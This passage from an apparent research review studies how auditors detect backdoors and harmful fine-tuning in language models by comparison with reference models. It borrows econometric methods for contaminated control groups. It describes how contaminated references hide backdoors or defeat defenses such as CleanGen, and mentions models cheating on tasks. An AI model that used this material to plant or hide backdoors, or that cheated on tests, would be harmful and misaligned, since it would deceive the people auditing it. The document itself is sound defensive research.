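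The controls gave almost the same ranks. BadMagic was again first in both versions, and the Musk and classical music words came second and third. The method had identified words the models learned to recognize, but a model can recognize a word without misbehaving in response to it. The researchers recommend adding each candidate word to ordinary prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change.

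The study used the controls only as suspects, never as the reference in place of the base model. With a control as the reference, much of the refusal training should cancel out, which would remove the first false detection. But the control also learned to recognize the trigger, so the clue that pointed to "BadMagic" would probably cancel out too. A matched control may therefore be a clean reference for finding the behavior but still hide evidence of the trigger.

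The controls also don't represent every innocent explanation. A company might fine-tune a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, and the method would probably rank "whale" high for that model too. Each backdoor made up 20 to 50 percent of its training data, far more than a real attack might use. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little. They also found that deliberate evasion could defeat every method they tested.

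### Banks of reference models

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with many fine-tuned references at once. Its method, TRACE, uses only the models' weights to estimate how strongly fine-tuning pushed a model toward complying with harmful requests.

The auditor starts with a base model that they trust and fine-tunes copies of it to make three banks of references. One bank trains only on compliant answers to harmful requests, another only on refusals of such requests, and the third only on ordinary tasks such as chat, math and coding. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives its update. Let C be the average update in the harmful bank, and N the average of the other two banks, with equal weight for each. TRACE finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring aC + bN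 as close as possible to the suspect's update, then calculates

s = a / (a + b)

A score near 1 means the suspect's update resembles harmful training, and a score near 0 means it resembles the alternatives.

The researchers tested this on 760 models whose training data contained between 0 and 100 percent harmful examples. Within each of four model families, the rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was at least 0.986. They also trained matched pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, changing only whether the model complied with the harmful requests or refused them. A randomly chosen compliant model scored higher than a randomly chosen refusing one 98.8 percent of the time. TRACE has an advantage here over the token readouts that flagged refusal words, because one of its banks represents refusal training.

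Even small banks preserved most of the ordering. With one model in each bank, the correlation on a separate set of models was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the family. With sixteen, it was between 0.97 and 0.98. Larger banks mainly made the scores more stable. For Llama, the standard deviation between randomly drawn banks fell from 0.09 with one model per bank to 0.03 with eight and less than 0.01 with sixteen. By the researchers' criteria, four models per bank were enough for Llama and Mistral, and eight for Qwen and OLMo.

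This stability comes from averaging out random differences between training runs. Averaging does not help if every model in a bank has the same fault. Suppose some harmful compliance has found its way into the supposedly harmless banks, so that their average update is (1 − c)N + cC instead of N. If updates combined exactly in proportion, substituting this into the equation for the suspect's update would change the score to

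s′ = (s − c) / (1 − c)

or to zero if s is less than c. With c = 0.1, a suspect that should score 0.2 would score 0.11, and one that should score 0.1 would score zero. The number of models in the bank does not appear in the formula. Bao and colleagues found that real updates do not combine this neatly, so the formula is only a rough guide.

A contaminated base model would cause a different problem. If the base model already complied with harmful requests, a suspect model that merely kept that tendency could score close to zero.

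TRACE also needs references for the right kind of behavior. Bao and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced toxic answers when the prompt contained a trigger. With the original banks, a backdoored model got a higher (less safe) score than a clean one only 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When backdoor examples made up 25 or 50 percent of the training data, every backdoored model scored lower than every clean model from the same family.

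Adding a bank of 24 backdoored references raised the figure to 72 percent on average, but only to 56 percent for OLMo. With eight backdoored references, it was about 35 percent, still worse than chance. A bank that is more than large enough for detecting harmful compliance may therefore be far too small for detecting a backdoor.

### The missing experiment

No published test of model diffing appears to plant the same hidden behavior in both the suspect and the reference to measure how detection changes. The closest work is on defenses against backdoors in models already in use.

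*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checks each token as the suspect generates it. If the suspect gives the token at least 20 times the probability that a reference does, the defense discards it and uses the reference to generate a replacement. Across five attacks, this reduced success rates from 20–77 percent to 3 percent or less. The paper reports that the defense still works if the reference has a backdoor, as long as the same attacker did not compromise both models. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), which averages a suspect's weights with those of other models to weaken a backdoor, similarly assumes that any backdoors in the other models are different.

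A reference that shared very little of the backdoor could defeat Li and colleagues' method. If the suspect assigns the attacker's token a probability of 90 percent, the check misses the token as soon as the reference assigns it more than 4.5 percent. The reference's backdoor could be too weak for ordinary testing to reveal and still let the attacker's text through.

*SpecGuard* (2026) comes closest to the missing case. It looks for backdoors during speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. Its main setting assumes the draft model is clean, but it also studies a poisoned one. It relies on the record of accepted and rejected tokens, so it does not test methods that compare activations or weights.

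Researchers could run a limited version of the missing experiment with existing models. Petrowitsch and colleagues have released their two whale models, which share a base and a behavior but have different triggers. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for each when the base model was the reference. If one whale model served as the reference for the other, the whale words would probably fall in the ranking. The weight-based method might still find them, because two models can learn the same behavior through different weights. However, it reads each direction forward and backward, so the auditor could not tell from the words alone which model had the behavior.

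The secret-suffix models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested could be used for a second experiment because they belong to a set of five with essentially the same backdoor but different suffixes. If one served as the reference for another, the harmful requests that revealed the backdoor might no longer stand out, since both models' refusals were weakened in the same way. The suspect's own suffix should still stand out, but an auditor would not know what it was.

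These comparisons would test a shared behavior with different triggers. A fuller experiment would give both models the same trigger and vary how reliably the reference responds to it. For example, researchers could prepare references with otherwise identical training that misbehave 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent as often as the suspect when the trigger appears.

Researchers should also vary how the models came to share the backdoor. In one version, the suspect and reference would inherit it from a common ancestor, and researchers would then weaken it in the reference by training that model on normal answers to the trigger. In the other, each model would learn the backdoor separately. The results would show whether an inherited backdoor cancels more completely than a separately learned one when the models are compared.

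Each condition needs several separately trained pairs, because a single pair could give an unusual result. Suppose auditors find the behavior in 90 percent of suspects when the reference is clean and in 50 percent when it is partly contaminated. Testing for that difference would take about 17 pairs per condition, according to Miller's formula for the number of prompts, which also applies to pairs of models. Five levels of contamination in each of the two versions would require about 170 pairs. That is a lot of training, but Bao and colleagues used 760 models in their main experiment alone.

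The auditors should not know which references are contaminated. Some should receive clean suspects with contaminated references, to show how often the comparison leads them to blame the wrong model. Others should examine the suspects without a reference. If they find the behavior more often than auditors with a contaminated reference, using that reference is worse than using none.

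## Contaminated control groups in econometrics

Nobody has yet run that experiment on language models, but economists have faced the same problem for decades. People in a control group may get the treatment elsewhere, or be affected by it through neighbors and relatives who received it. Economists have worked out how each kind of contamination changes what a comparison of the two groups measures.

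### Controls who find a substitute

In the late 1980s, the US government evaluated a job training program by randomly choosing which eligible applicants could enter. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) examined the program's classroom training. Many rejected applicants found similar courses elsewhere, and about 40 percent of those accepted dropped out. The experiment therefore compared two groups that each contained both trained and untrained people.

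A small difference between such groups can mean that the program adds little to what is already available, but it does not mean that training itself has little effect. When Heckman and colleagues allowed for both substitution and dropout, the training looked substantially more effective. Randomization alone could not give them this result, because the people who chose to take another course might have differed from the rest.

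The simplest version of the problem takes a few lines of algebra. Let μ be the average outcome without the treatment and τ the effect of a full dose. If everyone in the treated group gets the full dose and the controls get a share c of it on average, the difference between the groups is

D = (μ + τ) − (μ + cτ) = (1 − c)τ

Dividing by 1 − c recovers the full effect:

τ = D / (1 − c)

If a share t of the treated group takes the training and a share c of the control group takes equivalent courses, the difference between the groups' average outcomes is (t − c)τ, where τ is the training's effect. With 60 percent of the treated group trained and 30 percent of the controls in equivalent courses, the measured difference would be only 30 percent of the training's effect.

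The correction assumes that the two groups would have had the same average outcome without the treatment, that a full dose would affect both equally, and that a partial dose has a proportional effect. It also requires a value for c, which is the hardest part for an auditor. In the earlier example of a suspect and a sibling that both recommend a bank, tainted data added 18 points to the suspect's rate and 13 to the sibling's, so c is 13/18. Dividing the 5-point difference by 1 − 13/18 gives the correct effect of 18 points. But the auditor needs the base model's rate to calculate c this way, and could simply subtract that rate from the suspect's, so the correction is useful only when c comes from another source.

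Labor economists can ask people in the control group whether they took another course. An auditor might instead use training records to compare how much tainted text each model was trained on, but the effect may not be proportional to the amount. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If the suspect was trained on 250 and the reference on 100, c would be 0.4 by document count. But the reference would have no working backdoor, so the unadjusted difference between the models would already be correct, and dividing it by 1 − c = 0.6 would overstate the effect by two-thirds.

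Even when the assumptions hold, the correction becomes useless as c approaches 1. The table shows how small errors change the corrected estimate when the true effect is 20 points.

| True value of c | True difference | Corrected estimate if the measured difference is off by 4 points | Corrected estimate if the auditor's c is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 points | 15 to 25 | 19 to 21 |
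| 0.5 | 10 points | 12 to 28 | 18 to 22 |
| 0.75 | 5 points | 4 to 36 | 17 to 25 |
| 0.9 | 2 points | −20 to 60 | 13 to 40 |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Testing more prompts would narrow the ranges in the third column but not the fourth, because the prompts provide no information about c. When c is 1, the difference is zero for any value of τ, and the formula divides zero by zero. If the true c is 1 but the auditor uses a slightly different value, the corrected estimate is still zero, however large the true effect.

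The closest case among models is a reference model that acquired the behavior from a different source. Suppose two developers buy preference data from different companies, and both datasets reward flattery. An auditor who compares the two models may find that one company's data produces no more flattery than the other's, but would be wrong to conclude that the data doesn't cause flattery.

### Groups treated at different rates

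Economists often have no randomized experiment, so they compare changes instead of levels. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a control group from the change in a treated group over the same period. Any permanent difference between the groups cancels out. The estimate is correct if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, an assumption known as parallel trends. With language models, the period could be a training stage or the time between two releases.

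In many studies, the treatment becomes more common in both groups, but faster in one. Economists then usually divide the difference-in-differences of the outcome by the difference-in-differences of the treatment rate. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) reports that 10.1 percent of all papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used this ratio or a closely related regression. If both groups start untreated, the treated group becomes fully treated, and the control group's rate rises to c, the denominator is 1 − c, so the correction for substitution is a special case of this ratio.

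De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille worked out what the ratio measures when the treatment affects people differently. Let Δ be the average effect on people in the treated group who newly receive the treatment, and Δ′ the same for the control group. If trends are parallel and the effect on people who already had the treatment stays constant, the ratio equals

αΔ + (1 − α)Δ′

where α is the rise in the treated group's treatment rate divided by the difference between the two groups' rises. When the control group's rate goes up, α is greater than 1, so Δ′ has a negative weight.

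For example, suppose the treatment rate rises by 60 percentage points in the treated group and 40 in the control group. The difference is 20 points, so α is 3 and the ratio is 3Δ − 2Δ′. If the treatment benefits each newly treated person by 10 units in the treated group and 20 in the control group, the ratio is −10, so a treatment that helped everyone who received it appears harmful. This cannot happen when the control group's rate falls, because both weights are then positive.

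A reanalysis of a study by the economist Esther Duflo shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Duflo estimated the returns to education by comparing groups whose years of schooling had risen by different amounts. Schooling had also risen substantially in the control group, so her estimate depended heavily on the assumption that the returns were the same in both groups. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille formed a new control group in which schooling had not changed, and the estimate doubled. They prefer two other estimates, which fall between Duflo's and the doubled one, because these do not assume that the returns to schooling stay constant from one cohort to the next.

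An auditor has good reason to doubt that a treatment affects two models equally. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one cheat accepted made GPT-4.1 cheat far more often, while Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test. If the reference model is more susceptible than the suspect, a small dose of tainted data could change its behavior more than a larger dose changes the suspect's. An auditor who divided the difference in behavior change by the difference in doses could then get an estimate with the wrong sign.

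A partly treated control group causes no bias if its treatment rate and the effect of the treatment both stay the same over time. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) notes that such groups can be hard to find, but a released model with fixed weights always meets the condition. Because its behavior does not change either, subtracting its change leaves the suspect's change as it was. A fixed reference mainly helps to detect changes in the measurement, such as the variation between servers that Kaplan observed. If an auditor had tested two versions of the suspect on different servers, they could test the reference on both servers and subtract the difference in its results, provided the servers affect both models alike.

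### Controls treated earlier

Policies often start at different times in different places. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, found this variation in timing in half of the 93 difference-in-differences papers that five journals published in 2014 and 2015. The standard regression estimate for such data is a weighted average of all possible comparisons between two groups over two periods. Some of these comparisons use places that adopted the policy early as controls for places that adopted it later.

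If trends are parallel, a comparison of this kind gives

DID = E_late − (E_early,after − E_early,before)

where E_late is the average effect on the late adopters. The bracket is the change in the early adopters' effect between the period before the late adopters started and the period after. If the effect on the early adopters is constant, the bracket is zero and they are good controls, even though they have had the treatment all along.

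Using a state that has already adopted a policy as the control biases the estimate when the policy's effect grows over time. For example, a policy's benefit might be 1 point in its first year and rise by 1 point each year. One state adopts it five years before another, and the data end four years after the second adoption. The late state's benefit averages 2.5 points over those four years. The early state's benefit averaged 3 points in the five years before the second adoption and 7.5 points in the four years after, an increase of 4.5. Subtracting the early state's increase from the late state's gives an estimate of 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, although the policy helped both states every year.

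Goodman-Bacon repeated Stevenson and Wolfers's analysis of laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The standard regression suggested that the laws led to about 3 fewer suicides per million women. More than a third of the regression's weight came from comparisons between states that had changed their laws at different times, and the effect had changed a lot over time. The average effect was closer to 5 fewer suicides per million.

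*So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019) describes one remedy, which is to drop the comparisons that use already-treated places as controls and average the rest. This average gives more weight to short-run effects, because a place stops being a usable control once it adopts the policy. The last places to adopt have no later adopters to serve as controls.

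The closest case among models is a reference that acquired the behavior in an earlier training stage than the suspect did. Suppose both models go through chat training, and the suspect's chat data contain a backdoor that raises its rate of misbehavior from 0 to 20 percent. The reference's chat data are clean, but its pretraining data may have contained the same backdoor. The table compares the simple difference between the models after chat training with the difference-in-differences. The correct estimate is 20 percentage points in every row.

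| Backdoor in the reference | Reference's rate before chat training | Reference's rate after | Simple difference | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Constant | 15% | 15% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Emerges during chat training | 0% | 25% | −5 points | −5 points |
| Fades during chat training | 15% | 5% | 15 points | 30 points |

Unlike the simple difference, difference-in-differences completely removes the bias from a constant backdoor. But backdoors do not always stay constant. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor from pretraining rarely showed until clean fine-tuning taught the model the chat format. The reference in the third row behaves the same way, so the auditor would have seen no sign of the backdoor beforehand. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor could weaken as training continued on clean text. In the last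 row, such weakening makes difference-in-differences less accurate than the simple difference.

These calculations require measuring the suspect model as it was before it acquired the behavior. OpenAI could do this for GPT-5.5 if it kept a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning on text that mentioned goblins, but an outsider with only the released models could not.

### Spillovers

A treatment can also affect people who never receive it. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates the resulting bias into two parts. Let the direct effect be the effect of treating one place when no place nearby has the treatment. If trends would otherwise be parallel, then

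DID = direct effect + spillover on treated places − spillover on controls

The total effect of the program on treated places is the direct effect plus the average spillover on those places. An estimate of the total effect is therefore biased only by the average spillover on the controls, while an estimate of the direct effect is biased by both spillovers.

Butts applied this to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal program that brought dams and cheap electricity to part of the southern United States from the 1930s. A standard comparison of counties inside and outside the area estimated that the program reduced agricultural employment by 5.1 percent per decade between 1940 and 2000. But agricultural employment also fell in nearby control counties, by 3.7 percent per decade within 50 miles of the area, probably because farm workers left for factory jobs inside it. When Butts estimated separate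 effects for control counties up to 200 miles away, the estimated reduction inside the area grew to 7.4 percent per decade.

For manufacturing jobs, the bias went the other way. The standard estimate was an increase of 5.6 percent per decade, but nearby counties seem to have lost manufacturing jobs, which made the program look better by comparison. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 3.5 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. Spillovers shrink the estimated effect when they go in the same direction as the treatment's effect and exaggerate it when they go in the opposite direction.

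Spillovers also make it hard to choose a control group, because close neighbors are usually more similar to the treated area but also more exposed to the treatment. Federal Empowerment Zones gave tax incentives to businesses in poor neighborhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with neighborhoods that had applied and lost, most of them far away, and found large reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko used neighborhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the zones also helped the neighborhoods next to them.

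Sibling models involve the same tradeoff. A sibling shares the suspect's pretraining, which removes many irrelevant differences, but experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest it can also learn more easily from the suspect's outputs.

If spillovers stop beyond some distance, economists can remove the bias by excluding controls within that distance or by estimating the spillovers onto them separately. Butts notes that this assumption may not hold for large economic shocks, which can affect places far away. It is also doubtful for text on the public web, which developers anywhere can train on. Excluding a wider area leaves fewer controls, which makes the estimate less precise. In Xiao and Cheng's study of leaked benchmark questions, most benchmarks had no unexposed models left to serve as controls.

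Vazquez-Bare derived a similar formula for randomized experiments, in which the bias is the average spillover on treated people minus the average spillover on controls. The bias can be positive or negative. If the spillovers are equal, they cancel, and comparing the two groups gives the direct effect even though everyone in the experiment has affected everyone else.

The formula helps explain why a direct effect of about 16 percentage points almost disappeared from the difference between treated and control children in the Bogotá school attendance program. Having a treated sibling raised attendance by 14.4 points for untreated children and lowered it by 4.5 points for treated ones. If about 84 percent of children had a treated sibling, the spillover on controls would reduce the difference by about 12 points, and the spillover on treated children would reduce it by about 4 more. This would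 leave 0.6 points, which matches the reported difference.

When AI agents share a workspace, each can change the other's behavior. Suppose that, working alone, the suspect cheats on 40 percent of tasks and the reference never cheats. In a shared chat, the reference copies some of the cheats, and its rate rises to 15 percent. The reference also warns the suspect, whose rate falls to 30 percent. The difference between them shrinks from 40 points to 15. Of the 25 points lost, 15 come from the change in the reference and 10 from the change in the suspect. Using a reference that never copies would prevent only the first change, while running the models separately would prevent both.

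### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The equation D = (1 − c)τ applies exactly to language models because it is arithmetic about averages, whether of earnings or chatbot answers. Comparing the suspect model with its base model on identical prompts also avoids the need to assume parallel trends, since neither model changes on its own.

The main difference from auditing is that economists usually know what the treatment was and who received it. They can look up when a state changed its law or measure how far a county is from a dam. An auditor is still searching for the behavior and may not know what produced it or which models were exposed. Without that information, the auditor can use the formulas to calculate how large the bias would be under various assumptions, but not to correct it.

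An audit also has few models, often one suspect and one reference, whereas a control group of thousands of people averages out individual differences. Using more prompts makes each model's measured rate more precise, but it does not show how much that rate would have varied if the developer had repeated the training with the examples in a different order. Bao and colleagues needed several models in each reference bank to average out such variation. A treatment rate also makes more sense for a bank of models than for a single reference.

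Models also don't share a natural time axis. Employment figures for 1940 and 1960 cover the same twenty years in every county, but two developers may train for different numbers of steps, on different data, with the stages in a different order. It is therefore often unclear what it would mean for their models to have changed equally over the same period. An auditor with access to the weights can create a common period by giving both models the same additional training, although this might bring out or weaken a backdoor in one of them.

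Vazquez-Bare shows that if an experiment treats either everyone in a group or no one, it can measure only the effect of treating the whole group. Similarly, if every model in a family inherits a backdoor equally from its base, an auditor can't find it by comparing those models with each other, however many there are. The auditor needs a clean ancestor or a model from another family as the reference.

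Unlike an economist studying how dams affected Tennessee in the 1940s, an auditor can sometimes rerun the training. The developer can train a matched control by fine-tuning the same base model again without the suspicious examples. Comparing the two models gives a direct estimate of what those examples did, and repeating the training several times shows how much the result varies by chance. However, the developer has to know which examples to leave out, and a new model trained from a contaminated base will probably inherit the contamination.

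Repeating a large model's pretraining costs far more, so the developer would probably have to substitute a smaller model. Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked on models of very different sizes, so a small model might show whether a set of documents can plant a backdoor. It would be a less reliable guide to how strong the backdoor is in the large model after its later training.

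## Econometric diagnostics applied to reference models

Economists who suspect that a treatment has affected their control group can use a different group, examine the original group's earlier data, or run a comparison in which the true effect is zero. An auditor can run similar checks on reference models, often without retraining a model.

The checks are most useful when the auditor doesn't know what the hidden behavior is and so can't count how often the reference model shows it.

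### More distant references

After a terrorist attack on a Jewish center in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, reanalyzed car thefts on 876 city blocks to see how well this deterred thieves. They tried several control groups because the police might also have deterred thieves on neighboring blocks, or driven them there. The table shows the estimated change in monthly thefts per protected block.

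| Control blocks | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| One block away | +0.050 | −0.008 |
| One or two blocks away | −0.014 | −0.042 |
| More than two blocks away | −0.035 | −0.055 |

Only the last figure, −0.055, is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Still, the estimated reduction grows as the nearby blocks are excluded, as it would if the police had also deterred thieves there. A direct comparison supports this for August, when thefts one block away fell by 0.085 relative to the distant blocks. Subtracting −0.085 from −0.035 gives the +0.050 in the first row.

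The protected blocks contribute nothing to the gap between the first and last rows, which comes entirely from the difference between near and distant blocks. The same holds for models. If D_near and D_far are the suspect's differences from a near and a distant reference, then

D_far − D_near = (p_S − p_far) − (p_S − p_near) = p_near − p_far

Switching references can therefore reveal contamination only if one reference has more of the behavior than the other.

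A reference model can be distant from the suspect because they share fewer ancestors or less training data, or because no distillation links them. Suppose the suspect recommends a particular bank in 20 percent of its answers, while a sibling does so in 15 percent, another model from the same developer in 5 percent, and an older model from a different company never. Subtracting each reference's rate from the suspect's gives estimates of 5, 15 and 20 points. An estimate that grows with distance and then levels off suggests that the near references are contaminated and the distant ones are not.

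Averaging the references would blur this pattern. Butts gives a simulated example in which the average spillover within 60 miles of a treated area is about 0.6. Dividing those 60 miles into rings shows a spillover of 1 or more within the first 15 miles and none beyond about 40. An auditor should likewise report results separately for each reference, or at least for each lineage.

The test also depends on ordering the references correctly. Celli and colleagues simulated a policy whose effects spilled over between US counties that share a border, then analyzed the data as if exposure depended on the distance between the counties' centers. A 30-kilometer cutoff identified only 11 percent of the untreated counties that were exposed. The other exposed counties stayed in the control group, and the estimated average effect across all counties was less than half the true effect. A 60-kilometer cutoff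 identified 78 percent and removed most of that bias, but it also excluded more unexposed counties.

A model's family tree can mislead an auditor in the same way. For example, Qwen3 32B looks unrelated to Olmo 3 but was used to train it. The auditor needs to check ancestry, data and distillation separately, since two models can be close in only one of these respects.

More distant references are also less comparable. *Causal Inference for Spatial Treatments* (2020) estimates how grocery stores affect visits to restaurants by comparing restaurants close to a store with others in an outer ring. The estimates are fairly sensitive to the choice of outer ring, partly because the neighborhoods differ in other ways. Models from different families differ in style, formatting and what they refuse, so the measured difference between the audited model and a reference can grow with distance even if none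 of the references has the hidden behavior.

The signal sometimes shrinks with a more distant reference, as it did when Haselhorst and colleagues compared a Qwen suspect with a reference built from Llama. A weaker signal is therefore not evidence that the closer reference lacked the hidden behavior.

The distance test cannot detect contamination that is equally strong at every distance. Butts argues that a cutoff that is slightly too short still removes most of the bias, because spillovers usually fade with distance, but the effect of poisoned text on the public web may not fade this way. If the estimate stays the same as the references become more distant, they may all be clean or all equally contaminated.

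### Weighting and excluding references

An auditor with several reference models has to decide how much weight to give each. Economists often use a synthetic control, a weighted average of untreated units called donors. They choose weights that make the average follow the treated unit as closely as possible before the treatment, then interpret any later gap between the two as the effect.

For models, everyday prompts could play the part of the period before treatment. The auditor would choose weights w_j, adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the references' scores matches the suspect's score on those prompts. On a test prompt x, the difference would be

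D(x) = y_S(x) − Σ_j w_j y_j(x)

If contamination adds b_j to the score of each reference j, it changes D by −Σ_j w_j b_j. The same amount of contamination therefore distorts D more when the reference has a larger weight.

Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, found this problem in a well-known study of a California tobacco program that raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents in 1989. Nevada had a large weight in the synthetic California, but cigarette sales there rose after the tax, probably because Californians crossed the border to buy them. This made the fall in California's sales look larger than it was. After Cao and Dowd adjusted for spillovers, the estimated effects for 1989 and 1990 were no longer statistically significant.

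They also warn that the weighting can favor contaminated donors if spillovers travel through the same connections that make two places similar. This is a serious concern for models, because a sibling is the reference most likely to have inherited the same behavior, and it will usually get a large weight. It shares the suspect's pretraining, so it usually matches the suspect best on everyday prompts.

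The obvious remedy is to exclude every donor that might be contaminated. Cao and Dowd measured the drawbacks of doing so in simulations with one treated unit, 13 contaminated donors, 37 clean donors and a true effect of 5. They moved the clean donors progressively further from the treated unit and compared their own method, which uses all the donors, with one that uses only the clean donors.

| | Clean donors only | All donors, with adjustment |
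|---|---|---|
| Typical error, clean donors similar to the treated unit | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Typical error, clean donors very different | 3.81 | 1.48 |
| Chance of detecting the effect, clean donors similar | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of detecting the effect, clean donors very different | 20–30% | 92% |

Excluding contaminated donors worked well when the clean ones resembled the treated unit. Otherwise, this method missed the effect at least 70 percent of the time. An auditor who rejects all the suspect model's siblings and keeps only old or unrelated models could miss a real behavior in the same way.

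Cao and Dowd's method first uses the pre-treatment data to estimate weights that relate each unit to the others. It then estimates the treatment effect and the spillovers together, choosing the values that best restore those relationships. The analyst must specify in advance which donors may be contaminated, and in the standard version at least one must be clean. If the treatment had affected all the donors equally, the equations would have no unique solution, because the weights add up to 1 and adding the same amount to every unit leaves the relationships unchanged. The same cancellation hides a behavior shared by every model.

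The method includes a test of whether the analyst's list of contaminated donors fits the data. Cao and Dowd stress that the test can provide evidence against the list but cannot show that the list is right. An auditor would have to get the list from training records or a distillation test, since the method cannot supply it.

A simpler check is to leave out one reference at a time and recalculate the estimate. Suppose the suspect recommends the bank in 20 percent of its answers, and so does each contaminated reference, while clean references never do. With five equally weighted references, the results in percentage points are:

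| Contaminated references | Estimate with all five | After leaving out a contaminated one | After leaving out a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | — |

When only one of the five references is contaminated, leaving it out raises the estimate by 4 points, while leaving out any other lowers it by 1, so the contaminated model stands out. When four are contaminated, the clean model stands out instead, so an auditor who discards the unusual reference would discard the only useful one. When all five are contaminated, the estimate stays the same whichever one the auditor leaves out.

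### A second control group

Choosing a reference model to test a particular suspicion is more useful than adding reference models at random. *The Role of a Second Control Group in an Observational Study* (Rosenbaum, 1987) explains that the value of a second control group depends on what the researcher knows about the possible biases. At best, two control groups can show that the usual adjustments are inadequate and even put bounds on the true effect, but at worst the second group adds little.

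An auditor worried about distillation could choose one reference that trained on a certain teacher's answers and another released before that teacher existed. If the worry is poisoned web text, the second reference could be one pretrained on data from before the suspicious pages appeared. The two references should otherwise be as similar as possible. If they give different estimates, at least one estimate is misleading, and the difference between the references suggests why. If they agree, both may be clean, or both may have learned the behavior from a source the auditor didn't consider.

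With more than two references, the auditor also needs a rule for combining the results. A cautious rule is to report a behavior only if the suspect differs from every reference. This filters out false alarms caused by one reference's quirks. But a single reference that shares the suspect's hidden behavior is enough to hide it, because the comparison with that reference will show no difference.

Suppose each of five references is contaminated independently with probability 0.3. The chance that all five are clean is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the cautious rule, which reports a behavior only when the suspect differs from every reference, would miss the behavior about 83 percent of the time. A rule that reports a behavior when the suspect differs from at least one reference would miss it only if all five were contaminated, which has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

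That small number depends on independence. If there is also a 10 percent chance that all five inherited the behavior from a common source, the probability that all are contaminated becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.002 ≈ 0.10

The table extends the calculation to rules between these two. It assumes that comparing the suspect with a clean reference always reveals the behavior and comparing it with a fully contaminated one never does. The last column covers the case where the suspect and all five references are clean, and each comparison has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

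| Number of references the suspect must differ from | Behavior missed, independent contamination | Behavior missed, with 10% chance of common inheritance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 22.6% |
| At least 2 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 47.2% | 52.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| All 5 | 83.2% | 84.9% | Less than 0.01% |

Requiring two differences looks like a reasonable compromise here, but the estimated false alarm rates are too low. All five comparisons involve the same suspect model, so a harmless oddity in its writing could produce five false alarms at once.

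Contaminated references also cause false alarms, because a clean suspect differs from a reference that has the behavior. If each reference is contaminated with probability 0.3 and the method ignores the sign of the difference, the rule that flags a suspect for differing from any one reference would flag a clean suspect at least 83 percent of the time. The auditor can avoid most of these errors by using a method that keeps the sign or by checking which of the two models produces the behavior.

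Adding more references of the same kind does not solve the problem of common inheritance. Going from five references to ten lowers the chance that all are independently contaminated to about 6 in a million, but the chance that all inherited the behavior from a common source stays at 10 percent. Adding one reference from outside that source would help more than adding five from within it.

### The suspect's own history

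An analyst can avoid the need for a control group by using the treated unit's own past to forecast what would have happened without the treatment. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the forecast. Celli and colleagues did this for the protected blocks in Buenos Aires and estimated that monthly thefts per block fell by 0.049 in August and 0.046 in September. Both figures are close to the estimates from the most distant control blocks, which suggests that those blocks were not badly contaminated.

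Celli and colleagues found that if clean controls exist but the analyst doesn't know which they are, comparisons with a control group cannot, in general, determine any of the average effects the paper considers. A forecast from past data can still determine the average total effect on the treated units and on the whole population, even if the treatment has affected every control. This requires that the treatment had no effect before it began, that the outcome would have kept developing in the same way without the treatment, and that the past data are good enough to predict that outcome.

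Forecasts are less precise than comparisons with controls when good controls are available. In the county simulation, which had five periods of earlier data, both approaches were nearly unbiased if the analyst knew which counties were clean. But the forecasts' estimates of the average effect on treated counties varied about five times as much as the comparisons' estimates.

For a model, the history is a series of training checkpoints. Comparing the suspect with its base model uses the simplest forecast, which is that the rate of the behavior would have stayed the same. Earlier checkpoints show whether the rate was already changing. If it was 2, 5, 8 and 11 percent at four equally spaced checkpoints and 20 percent after the next stage of training, it rose 9 points from the last checkpoint. But continuing the trend would have brought it to 14 percent, so only 6 of those points are unexplained.

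A series of checkpoints can also reveal a contaminated sibling. In the earlier example, comparing the suspect with a sibling showed only 5 points of an 18-point increase. If the suspect's checkpoints were steady before the fine-tuning, comparing the suspect with a forecast from those checkpoints shows all 18 points. The 13-point difference is the increase that the sibling's own training caused in the sibling.

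An auditor who can't name the behavior can compare each checkpoint with the one before it. Neighboring checkpoints differ by a short period of training, so there are few irrelevant differences to sort through. The differences also add up to the whole change:

(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_{T−1}) = y_T − y₀

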